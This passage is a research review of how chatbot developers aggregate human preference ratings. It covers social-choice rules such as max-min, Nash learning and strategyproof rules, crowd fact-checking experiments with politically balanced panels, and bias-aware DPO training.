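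These results probably overstate what the rule could do for political disputes. In the paper's smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A review can easily be both, and the max-min chatbot learned to write such reviews. There may be no answer about abortion that satisfies both sides in the same way.

The max-min rule also gives small camps something close to a veto. Suppose there is a fourth answer, *e*, in which the chatbot declines to discuss the topic. Camps A and B both score it 0.3. A third camp, with 1 percent of the raters, scores *m* at 0.1, *e* at 0.2 and the partisan answers at 0. The rule now picks *e*, because its lowest score is 0.2 and the lowest for *m* is 0.1, although 99 percent of raters much prefer *m*. Similarly, if a fringe camp rejects a well-established fact, the rule will steer the chatbot away from stating it.

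The result also depends on how the developer divides raters into camps. Suppose 80 percent of raters favour *a*, and the developer groups raters by age instead of politics. If every age group is also split 80/20, each group's average is 0.8 for *a* and 0.7 for *m*. The max-min rule then picks *a*, whereas with political camps it would have picked *m*. Even if the camps are found automatically, someone still has to choose how many to look for. In their tests, Chakraborty and colleagues knew there were two camps.

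Satisfaction is also hard to compare between camps, because the Bradley-Terry model determines only the gaps between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward in one camp's model would not change how well it fits that camp's choices. The developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each camp's scale, and that choice can change which camp appears to be worse off.

Raters can still gain by exaggerating under max-min. A chatbot can vary its answers, so a max-min rule may choose a mixture of them. If everyone scores honestly, the chatbot gives *m* every time. But if camp A's members claim to value *m* at 0.5 instead of 0.7, the chatbot gives *a* one time in six, to make up for the lower score, and *m* the rest of the time. Camp A's real average satisfaction rises from 0.70 to 0.75, while camp B's falls from 0.70 to 0.58.

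Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a milder alternative that doesn't require anyone to identify the camps. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of just one, and the range is wide where raters seem to disagree. The developer can then favour answers whose low-end score is still good. They tested the model on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling it which was which. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25 percent of tests with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Their model did so in 13 percent when it ranked answers by low-end score, though accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. It still couldn't tell an evenly split panel from an indifferent one by win rates alone.

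### How much satisfaction can comparisons lose?

Max-min training looks after the least satisfied camp. One can also ask whether ordinary training at least does well by the average person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = highest possible average satisfaction / average satisfaction achieved

Distortion is the worst-case ratio over all possible populations of raters, so a distortion of 2 means the method could deliver as little as half the achievable satisfaction. In the 60/40 example, a chatbot that always gives *a* achieves 0.6, while *m* would achieve 0.7, a ratio of about 1.17.

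Their analysis assumes that each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose between answers with some randomness. A number β describes how reliably they choose the answer they prefer. With β = 1, a person choosing between a perfect answer and a worthless one picks the perfect one 73 percent of the time, and with β = 5, 99 percent of the time. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

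(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 when β = 1 and 2.53 when β = 5. More reliable raters make the problem worse because mistakes are evidence of how strongly raters feel. People who barely prefer one answer to the other choose almost at random, while people who have a strong preference rarely make mistakes. When everyone chooses reliably, this evidence disappears.

The proof uses a population much like the college applicants. For example, with β = 5, 1 percent of people might value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 99 percent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at about 0.004. The minority's reliable votes balance the majority's nearly random ones, so every comparison splits 50/50. The special answer gives about 2.5 times as much average satisfaction as any other, but it can't be identified from the votes.

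Standard reward-model training does worse than this minimum. If nothing limits how far training can move the chatbot, the worst-case distortion is at most the square of the minimum, or about 6.4 when β = 5. For large β, it is at least roughly β. Developers normally set a limit to keep the chatbot close to its pretrained version, and Gölz and colleagues show that the worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their example depends on raters comparing a very different mix of answers from the one the chatbot would normally produce, and they leave open how large the distortion can get when the two mixes match.

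An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum, with or without the limit. It skips the reward scores and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes. But this guarantee doesn't protect a minority. In the 60/40 example, *a* beats both rivals, so Nash learning gives *a* every time and camp B gets nothing. On an even panel, every mix of answers ties with every other, so the rule doesn't favor *m*.

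Nash learning has a clearer advantage when majority preferences form a cycle. If three equal camps rank the answers *a*, *m*, *b*; *m*, *b*, *a*; and *b*, *a*, *m*, then two thirds of raters prefer *a* to *m*, two thirds prefer *m* to *b*, and two thirds prefer *b* to *a*. No set of rewards can represent this, because *a* would need a higher reward than *m*, *m* a higher reward than *b*, and *b* a higher reward than *a*. Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time. The drawback is that users asking the same question would get different answers by chance.

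*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows, if the raters' preferences can take any form. Two unified camps can't produce a cycle, since the larger camp's ranking decides every vote. Political opinion probably falls between these two cases, with cycles most likely where the camps are divided internally.

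### Rules that make honesty pay

If raters can gain by exaggerating, a developer may want a strategyproof rule, under which nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study such rules, assuming that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of an answer's features. They show that a rule is strategyproof only if it gives each rater the chatbot behaviour they like best from a menu determined by the other raters' reports. A rater therefore cannot add options to their own menu by exaggerating.

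One rule of this kind holds a separate vote on each two-way choice the chatbot will face and ignores how strongly people feel. People therefore gain nothing by exaggerating their feelings, but if a simple majority decides each vote, the larger camp in the 60/40 example wins them all.

Another is random dictatorship, which picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. It would choose *a* 60 percent of the time, *b* 40 percent of the time, and *m* never. Camp A's average satisfaction would be 0.6 and camp B's 0.4, whereas *m* would give both 0.7. So random dictatorship protects against dishonesty but leaves both camps less satisfied on average than the compromise would.

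Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe rules that maximise average satisfaction while limiting how badly any group can do, with max-min as a special case. Suppose camp A has 80 percent of the raters. Always giving *a* produces the highest average but leaves camp B with 0. If the developer requires at least 0.35 for every camp, the best solution is to give *a* and *m* half the time each. Camp A then gets 0.85, camp B gets 0.35, and the overall average falls only from 0.80 to 0.75.

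A floor like this avoids the extremes of majority dominance and a minority veto, but someone has to choose its level. It also brings back the incentive to exaggerate. If camp B's members claim that *m* is worth only 0.35 to them, the chatbot has to give *m* every time to reach the floor, and their real satisfaction doubles to 0.7.

### Giving each camp its own answer

The rules so far assume that the chatbot behaves the same way for every user. Many chatbots now store information about their users, so a developer could avoid the conflict by giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a training method for this. The developer lists the groups in advance, and one person can belong to several. The method uses one comparison per rater and gives every listed group the same distortion guarantee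 that Nash learning gives the whole population.

The main experiment used people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers simulated one comparison for each person and used held-back ratings to measure satisfaction. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning. The guarantee becomes much stronger when members of a group share a favourite. The distortion can then approach 1, meaning that the group loses almost nothing.

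In the minimum wage example, this would mean giving *a* to camp A and *b* to camp B, so everyone would get their favourite answer and no panel would have to compromise. This works well for coffee, and perhaps for tone or length. But if the question is whether unemployment fell, it means telling one camp something false because its members prefer to hear it, and this would still count as a perfect result under the distortion measure.

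## Experiments: politically balanced panels judging whether news is true

On factual questions, a developer needs accurate labels. In 2021, three teams published experiments that come close to testing whether politically balanced panels can produce them. Ordinary Americans from both parties rated news articles for accuracy, a task similar to judging chatbot answers, and the researchers compared the panels' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers or journalists.

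### Headlines judged in half a minute

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked out as worth checking. Just over half were political. The researchers hired 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw only the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles, except that half the participants also saw the publisher's web address. They rated each article on seven scales, such as how true, reliable and unbiased it was, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings into one accuracy score. People spent about 36 seconds on each article, so few could have looked anything up.

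To build a balanced panel, the researchers drew equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans at random from the hundred or so people who had rated an article. They did this 1,000 times for each panel size, up to 26 people.

Three professional fact-checkers provided the benchmark by reading each article in full and researching its main claim. All three gave the same verdict on only 49 percent of the articles, and the average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62 (0.56 on political articles).

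When raters could see the publisher, the average rating from a panel of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly below 0.62. With 22 raters, the correlation was 0.66, significantly above 0.62. Given one true article and one that was not true, a panel of 26 scored the true one higher 86 percent of the time. Individual raters often got articles wrong even when the panel did well.

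### Stories less than three days old

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reported less encouraging results in *Moderating with the Mob*. They collected popular articles from low-quality news sites that leaned left, leaned right or had no clear lean. About 90 Americans recruited through a survey firm judged each of the 135 articles, giving 12,883 ratings in total. Raters received the full article, and they and the fact-checkers had to finish within 72 hours of its publication, often before anyone had published a check of the story.

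The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the right answer. Two of them describe the results in *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021). A single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8 percent of the time. Crowds stayed below 63 percent under simple voting rules, whether the researchers drew them at random or balanced them by ideology. Crowds made up only of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64 percent. The best machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for a fact-checker on the same articles.

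### Raters who looked for evidence

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues reused about 370 articles from the other two teams' collections. They also recruited on Mechanical Turk, but excluded anyone who failed a quiz on the instructions or did badly on four questions about politics. They classed people as liberal if they leaned both liberal and Democratic, conservative if they leaned both conservative and Republican, and moderate otherwise. Eighteen people from each group scored each article from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading).

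The researchers repeated this under three conditions, with different raters in each:

- **No research.** Raters opened the article, skimmed it for about a minute and scored it.
- **Own search.** Before scoring, raters also spent up to five minutes with a search engine, looking for evidence for and against the article, and submitted the best link they found.
- **Shared links.** Raters did not search. They looked at up to four links from the people who had: the most popular among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and overall.

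Four journalists, who had just completed a selective mid-career fellowship, also searched for evidence and scored the articles. The researchers set aside one journalist at a time and measured how well a panel's average predicted that person's scores. One journalist's scores correlated with another's at 0.65 on average, and the average of three journalists' scores correlated with the fourth's at 0.73. The table shows how many raters, drawn from all three political groups, it took to predict a journalist's scores equally well.

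| | No research | Own search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average scores | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | over 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | over 54 | 15.2 | over 54 |

A panel of 16 or more people who had searched for evidence predicted a journalist's judgments better than three other journalists did. The exact threshold is uncertain. When Resnick and colleagues repeated the analysis on random resamples of the articles, the panel size needed ranged from about 8 to 53. A panel of 16 predicted better than three journalists in 57 percent of the resamples, and a panel of 54 did so in 97 percent.

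Raters who shared links agreed with each other the most, but large panels of them predicted journalists' judgments less well than panels of people who had searched on their own. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the raters who shared links made correlated errors because they had all read the same few pages. The links came from all three political groups, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

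Searching also took more time and money. The researchers paid 50 cents per article without research and a dollar in the other two conditions. It would cost $8 an article to have eight people search, and they could match two journalists, while 54 people who did no research would cost $27 and still not match them.

The raters who did their own searches may have been more diligent to begin with, which could explain part of the benefit. Only 28 percent of those assigned to the own-search condition completed and passed the entry stage, compared with 41 percent in the no-research condition. Resnick and colleagues also warn that if platforms came to depend on such panels, people spreading false stories could plant web pages for raters to find.

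The results for political articles are more mixed. On the 109 political articles from Facebook's collection, searching raised the correlation between liberals and conservatives from 0.69 to 0.81 but barely changed how well raters predicted the journalists' judgments. With or without searching, it took about 15 raters to match two journalists, and even 54 could not match three. On 98 articles from fringe sites, many of them partisan, searching helped a great deal. Eight raters who searched matched two journalists, which 54 who did not search could not do. These subsets are small, so neither result is very precise, but a developer who saw only that liberals and conservatives agreed more could not tell whether their ratings had also moved closer to the journalists'.

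### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Resnick and colleagues found that the first two studies disagree partly because the teams scored performance differently. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is easier to predict because some of the individuals' quirks cancel out. If fact-checkers' scores correlate at 0.62 with each other, a crowd that correlates at 0.66 with the average of three would correlate at about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. Scored the same way as the fact-checkers, the crowd therefore did slightly worse than one of them, rather than slightly better.

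Chance may explain part of the gap in the other study, because an accuracy of around 65 percent on 135 articles has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Both studies also used only a few professionals, so one or two unusual ones could have shifted the benchmark.

Resnick and colleagues found that 19 people who searched still beat three journalists on the 98 fringe-site articles from Godel and colleagues' collection. This counts against the choice of articles as another cause, which had looked likely because Godel and colleagues used only low-quality sites. But the journalists were easier to beat on these articles because they agreed with each other much less.

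Having more information helps explain why Resnick and colleagues' raters did better than Allen and colleagues', who saw only a headline and one sentence. But raters in the third study had the full article and still did worst. Timing is a more likely reason for that, because they judged stories within three days, while the other two teams' raters judged them weeks or months later, when corrections and follow-up reports could have appeared. If timing is the reason, requiring raters to search would help less with a chatbot's answers about this week's news than with its answers about last year's.

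### How much of the accuracy came from balance

None of the three teams found that a balanced panel did better than a panel from either camp alone, though it should if opposed camps' errors cancel.

In Allen and colleagues' comparison of 26-person panels, all-Democrat panels agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than all-Republican panels did. They also agreed slightly more than balanced panels did, but that difference was well within chance. The main benefit of choosing only Democrats was that about half as many raters could match the agreement among fact-checkers. Choosing only people with high political knowledge, in equal numbers from both parties, had much the same effect. In the study of new stories, balancing a crowd by ideology had no clear advantage over choosing it at random, although a random sample of the public already includes both camps.

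Resnick and colleagues' results show a larger difference. The table gives the number of raters needed in the own-search condition, where all the panels did best.

| Panel | To match one journalist | To match two | To match three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals only | 2.1 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Liberals, moderates and conservatives | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Conservatives only | 5.5 | over 18 | over 18 |

Measured against the journalists' scores, a liberal panel got worse when conservatives were added, and a conservative panel improved when liberals were added. This looks more like mixing better and worse raters than like opposite errors cancelling. But eight mixed raters achieved a result that 18 conservatives could not, so mixing still protects a developer who doesn't know which camp is better informed.

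Liberal and conservative raters also differed little on average, so a balanced panel had little political bias to cancel. Among raters who searched, the average scores of 18 liberals and 18 conservatives had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.94 for two random groups of 18. Most of the disagreement between any two raters was noise specific to each person, which a larger panel of only liberals or only conservatives would also have reduced.

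Panel size had the largest effect. In the own-search condition, going from one rater to 18 raised the correlation with a journalist's judgments from 0.52 to 0.74. Searching raised the correlation for a single rater from 0.46 to 0.52, and panels that searched reached a level of accuracy that no panel without research matched, even with 54 people.

Allen and colleagues suggest that if raters deliberately misreport to promote their side's stories, the distortions would cancel, because they expect both parties to do this about equally. They did not test this. They also point out that the United States has two parties of similar size, and that elsewhere a majority might outvote a minority and rate falsehoods about the minority as true.

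They also did not see the benefit that earlier experiments had found in mixing intuitive and analytical thinkers. Mixed crowds were no better than all-analytical ones and possibly slightly worse.

### The benchmark's own lean

These comparisons depend on fact-checkers and journalists being a fair standard. Allen and colleagues cite a Poynter report that 70 percent of Republicans, and half of Americans overall, think fact-checkers are biased. If the professionals lean left, liberal panels would look accurate partly because they lean left too.

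Suppose two articles, one criticising a Republican senator and the other a Democratic one, each deserve a 4 on the scale of 1 to 7. Liberals score them 3 and 5, conservatives score them 5 and 3, and the journalists score them 3.5 and 4.5. A balanced panel averages 4 for both, which is correct. Yet the liberals look accurate because they put the articles in the same order as the journalists, while the balanced panel appears to have missed a difference. The ratings could be identical if the articles really deserved a 3 and a 5, but then the liberals would be right and the balanced panel would have averaged away a real difference.

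Resnick and colleagues accept that their data cannot show whether the journalists were biased. The journalists' scores were closer to the liberals' than to the conservatives'. If ideology caused the liberals' errors, the journalists must have shared some of it, but if the liberals simply knew less than the journalists, the closer scores would not imply that the journalists were biased. The researchers still think journalists are the best standard available, because fact-checkers follow established procedures and journalists generally try to keep their opinions out of their professional judgements.

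Some evidence supports the fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues found that, among both Republicans and Democrats, people who knew more about politics or did better on puzzles that reward careful thought agreed more with the fact-checkers. It is hard to see why better-informed Republicans would agree more if the fact-checkers' ratings mainly measured liberal opinion. Republicans also agreed with the fact-checkers less than Democrats did on non-political articles, where party lean should matter less.

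Other results suggest that the choice of professionals matters. Resnick and colleagues rescored their raters on Facebook's articles using Allen and colleagues' three fact-checkers in place of their own four journalists. In the no-research condition, 18 conservatives had been too few to match one journalist, but eight were enough to match one fact-checker. The number of liberals needed rose slightly, from about four to about five. Both teams concluded that their overall results held up under either benchmark, but this check cannot detect a lean that both groups of professionals share.

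Allen and colleagues did not pay raters extra for agreeing with the fact-checkers, because the crowd could then be accused of the same bias as the fact-checkers. This precaution would also suit a chatbot developer.

A better test would use claims that a public record later settles, such as claims about next month's unemployment figure, the outcome of a trial or what a bill will contain when it passes. Liberal, conservative and balanced panels and the fact-checkers would all judge the claims before the answers were known, and researchers would score their judgments against the record. The researchers could then see which camp made larger errors, whether the two camps erred in opposite directions and whether the fact-checkers shared one camp's mistakes. The test would not cover everything that the 2021 raters judged, because an article can mislead readers without containing a false statement.

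### Letting raters see one another's estimates

In all three studies, raters worked alone. Other researchers have let people see one another's answers and revise their own, in some cases on questions whose correct answers are on record.

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, put people in groups of only Democrats or only Republicans. They asked factual questions that tend to divide the parties, such as how much unemployment changed under Barack Obama. Each person gave an estimate, then twice saw the average estimate of others in their party and could revise their own.

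Individual estimates became 35 percent more accurate after members of the same party saw one another's estimates, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019). The two parties' estimates also moved closer together, although neither party had seen the other's. Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) describe the usual explanation in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*. People whose first estimate is nearly right tend to revise it less, so the others move towards them and the average shifts towards the truth.

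The improvement therefore did not depend on having an opposed camp in the group. Averaging the two camps also has limits. On one question, both parties overestimated the unemployment rate under Obama, Republicans by more. An even mix of their estimates would still have been too high, and further from the truth than the Democrats' average.

Groups that include both camps can also improve. In *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) formed networks with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and showed people their neighbours' average answer. Centola has said that such exchange can eliminate polarization and improve both sides' understanding of climate change. Allen and colleagues read this line of research as showing that exchange helps both balanced and one-party groups, with better results in balanced ones.

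The form of the answers also matters, as it did with ballots. Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker (2021), in *Probabilistic social learning improves the public’s judgments of news veracity*, asked 900 people in politically mixed groups of 20 to judge news items that the fact-checking site Snopes had classified as true or false. Some groups exchanged yes-or-no answers, and others exchanged estimates, from 0 to 100, of how likely an item was to be true. Republicans initially trusted more of the items than Democrats did. After the exchange, this gap was still about 14 percentage points in the yes-or-no groups, but was no longer statistically significant in the groups that exchanged probabilities. Those groups were also more likely to correct an initial mistake. A person's shift from 10 to 40 percent sure gives the others useful information that a yes-or-no answer would not show.

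The groups had nearly twice as many Democrats as Republicans, so this wasn't a test of balance. Most of the false items also leaned right, which means the gap in trust depended partly on which items the researchers chose.

Exchanging estimates does not always help. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends jointly on the structure of the network and the distribution of people's first estimates.

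It also depends on people wanting to be right. Becker notes that participants in the same-party experiment were motivated to be accurate, and that groups who wanted to stir up controversy might behave differently. The simulation in *When Networks Mislead* (2025) explores a related problem, in which partisans gain by exaggerating how good their own candidate is. Honest independents' accuracy in judging the candidates rose from about 80 to nearly 90 percent as they exchanged information, but clusters of partisans kept distorted beliefs however long they talked. Because the model gave partisans a reason to exaggerate, its results don't show how often real raters would.

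A developer would not need to recruit people from both camps if language models could play them. Chuang and colleagues tested this by repeating the same-party experiment with models from 2023. When they gave ChatGPT detailed partisan life stories and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, exchanging estimates reduced the groups' error by about 8 percent of the true value, compared with 33 percent for people. When they told it only to play "a typical Democrat" or "a typical Republican", the gap between the parties' estimates was, on average, the reverse of the gap found in people.

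## Experiments: models trained on ratings from opposed groups

The experiments with news articles ended with the panel's verdict. A chatbot developer uses such verdicts to train a model, and training can strengthen or weaken any bias in them. Ali and colleagues trained separate versions of a model on liberals' and conservatives' ratings to measure how much of each group's outlook carried over to the model.

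### One version for each camp

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Of these, 587 called themselves liberal or rather liberal, 300 centrist, and 208 conservative or rather conservative. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

All the questions were about gender, and some were openly hostile, such as "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?" An open model without safety training wrote the 1,761 answers. The researchers sometimes told it to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. So raters saw much rougher answers than a commercial chatbot usually gives.

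Liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed only modestly. After controlling for age, gender, ethnicity and country, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were about 27 percent higher than liberals' for emotional awareness and 28 percent higher for sensitivity. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other three scales, including toxicity.

Raters within each camp also disagreed considerably. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For toxicity, it was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, so a single rater represents either camp poorly.

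The researchers took equal numbers of emotional-awareness ratings from liberal and conservative raters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model, to train a liberal and a conservative version of each of seven open models. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each version's answers were emotionally aware. The liberal versions scored 0.049 higher than the conservative ones on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. Any difference in toxicity was small enough to be due to chance.

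Conservatives gave the higher ratings but produced the lower-scoring models. A likely reason is that training improves a model less when raters readily call its answers emotionally aware. But the result also depends on GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness. If that standard is closer to liberals' than to conservatives', the liberal versions would score higher even if neither group's standard were better. As a check, two experts scored 50 answers, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 85 percent of the time. The remaining disagreement is large enough that GPT-4o-mini could still have a five-point bias toward the liberal versions.

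The choice of training algorithm mattered about as much as the raters' politics. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together, DPO raised the emotional-awareness score by 0.084, while another algorithm raised it by only 0.029.

None of these scores measures whether an answer is true. Ali and colleagues came closest to testing this with 1,000 general-knowledge questions in subjects such as science and history, which were unrelated to the training and included only to show the models' general ability. According to the extended version of the paper, the liberal version did better for four of the seven models and the conservative version for three, and their average scores were within about 0.1 percentage points of each other.

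The extended version also lists every model the researchers trained, and none used equal shares of liberal and conservative ratings. Some were trained on one camp's ratings and others on ratings from all raters, more than half of whom were liberal. The difference of 0.049 is therefore between one camp's model and the other's, and it doesn't show how a model trained by a balanced panel would have done. An evenly mixed model would probably have scored between the two on emotional awareness, which would only show that training can average two tastes. To show that opposed biases cancel, the mixed model would have to make fewer factual errors than either one-camp model.

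### Keeping the disagreements

In the same experiment, Ali and colleagues tested how a developer should handle disagreement between raters, whatever the raters' politics. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained models on each version and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' responses from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic).

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
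| The average rating of each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating of each answer | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating of each answer | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Differences in the amount of data may explain part of this. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the answers, so requiring unanimity threw most of the data away. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating gave the model about three times as many labels as keeping one per answer.

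But the amount of data cannot explain why averages did better than majority votes, because both methods leave one label per answer. With three raters and a five-point scale, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Random tie-breaking probably explains why majority voting did little better than relying on one rater. If one rater in three found an answer toxic, the average still reflects that rating, while a majority vote discards it.

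Finer scales helped too. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the original five-point ratings, by 0.225 when the researchers merged them into three points, and by 0.198 with two. (The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data.)

These results may not carry over to factual questions. A rater who finds an answer insulting when two others do not may have noticed something real about how it will affect people, but keeping a rating based on a factual mistake, such as thinking unemployment rose when it fell, adds an error to the training data.

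### Raters who disagree with themselves

Agreement within a camp may be low because some members have no settled view, rather than because they hold different views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers often treat a rating as a preference when the rater had none. They draw on a long line of survey research in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave very different answers.

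They looked for similar instability in two public datasets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which records people's ratings of chatbot answers, the same person had rated two identical or nearly identical items in 683 cases. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of them. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, the ratings differed by that much in 36 percent of 673 cases, though the paired requests were less alike.

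Some of the differences were extreme. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical answer inconsistently. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, they thought the rater had a reason for each rating but focused on something different each time. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers inferred these explanations from the content without asking the raters.

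Raters' inconsistency averages out in a large panel only if it has no common direction. In PluriHarms it had one, as the more consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of the requests.

This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. A person who rates every request at 100 is perfectly consistent, so consistency may partly reflect a habit of giving high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

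They also found that ideology and demographic traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. A developer therefore can't avoid it by choosing raters from one camp, and should expect it in both halves of a balanced panel.

An evenly divided panel can produce the same 50/50 votes as one whose members have no real views. Asking the same raters the same question again would help distinguish the two, because people with firm views will usually repeat their choice, while people who choose at random will do so only half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small set of items, which would cost far less than repeating them all.

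One objection is that the raters weren't paying attention, but the paper reports that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. Another objection is that a better statistical model could deal with the problem, for example by including a separate term for each rater. The paper accepts that such models are available, but doubts that one model can correctly treat both a missing preference and a changeable one.

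### Estimating a bias instead of averaging it

A separate term for each rater may still help when the bias is stable. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) presents a version of DPO that estimates raters' biases during training so that the chatbot does not learn them.

The developer first names an attribute that should not count as quality, such as being the longer of two answers. Let a(A) be 1 if answer A has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let bₖ be rater k's bias towards it. Then

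P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + bₖ × (a(A) − a(B)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Without the last term, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. As in ordinary DPO, the score r(A) does not come from a separate reward model. It reflects how much more likely the chatbot has become to give answer A since training began.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Software marks which answers have the attribute.
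2. Training starts from the original chatbot, with every rater's bias set to zero.
3. For each judgement, the training program compares the rater's choice with the formula's prediction. It then adjusts both the chatbot and the bias estimates to make that choice more probable.
4. When training ends, the developer discards the bias estimates and keeps the chatbot.

The bias term changes how much the chatbot learns from each choice. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and every rater has a bias of 1 towards long answers. They choose the longer one about 73 percent of the time. Ordinary DPO starts by giving every choice the same weight, so in 100 choices, 73 adjustments towards the long answer outweigh 27 towards the short one. Once BA-DPO has estimated the bias correctly, each choice of the long answer gets a weight of 0.27 and each choice of the short one gets 0.73. The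 adjustments then cancel out, and the chatbot becomes no more likely to give long answers.

Each rater's bias is the average bias across raters plus that rater's own deviation from it. The chatbot is never given the rater's identity, so only the average can affect it. A simpler version that estimates one bias for everyone therefore produced almost the same chatbots.

### When a third of the raters lean the other way

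Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on three groups of 20 simulated raters, whose biases they knew. Each answer ended with a signature whose first name suggested a woman or a man and a Black or a white person. The original chatbots used names suggesting each gender and each race about half the time. All three groups of raters favoured women's names, but one group had the opposite racial preference from the other two.

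In the results for race, an opposed third of the panel offset some of the bias in the votes but gave no visible protection after training. Because that group dissented, the favoured names won only about two thirds of the comparisons in which nothing else differed. But after ordinary DPO, the chatbots gave those names a probability of about 0.99, compared with about 0.96 for women's names, which every group favoured.

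BA-DPO removed between 81 and 95 percent of these shifts, with no loss of quality according to a separate reward model. On the smaller of the two main chatbots, it worked slightly less well for race than for gender. The method learns from votes, and the average bias can't be inferred from votes alone when raters' biases differ. Suppose half the raters have a bias of +3 and the other half −1, so the average is +1. The first half choose the favoured answer 95 percent of the time and the second half 27 percent, so it wins 61 percent of the votes. If all raters had the same bias, a bias of only about +0.45 would produce that result.

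Ferrara and colleagues also tried two existing methods for handling disagreement between groups. The first gives extra weight to the groups that the model fits worst. It removed at most 18 percent of the shift, because it targets disagreement between groups and every group shared the bias. The second tries to identify the groups from raters' choices and then applies a max-min rule, much as Chakraborty and colleagues did. It put at least 54 of the 60 raters in a single group and barely reduced the bias towards women's names. The researchers wrote their own versions of both methods, so the original developers might have got better results.

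### Results with real raters

The second test used 30,847 judgements by 227 real people, who tended to prefer longer answers. Ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller chatbot's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words). BA-DPO removed about half of that increase.

Removing all of the increase in length might not have been right, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore used a check that doesn't require knowing the ideal length. If a chatbot has learned a bias towards length, its scores should predict raters' choices better when two answers differ in length than when they don't. For the smaller chatbot, this difference in accuracy was about 13 percentage points after ordinary DPO and at most 2 after BA-DPO. A method designed for length removed more of the increase, but the resulting chatbot favoured shorter answers.

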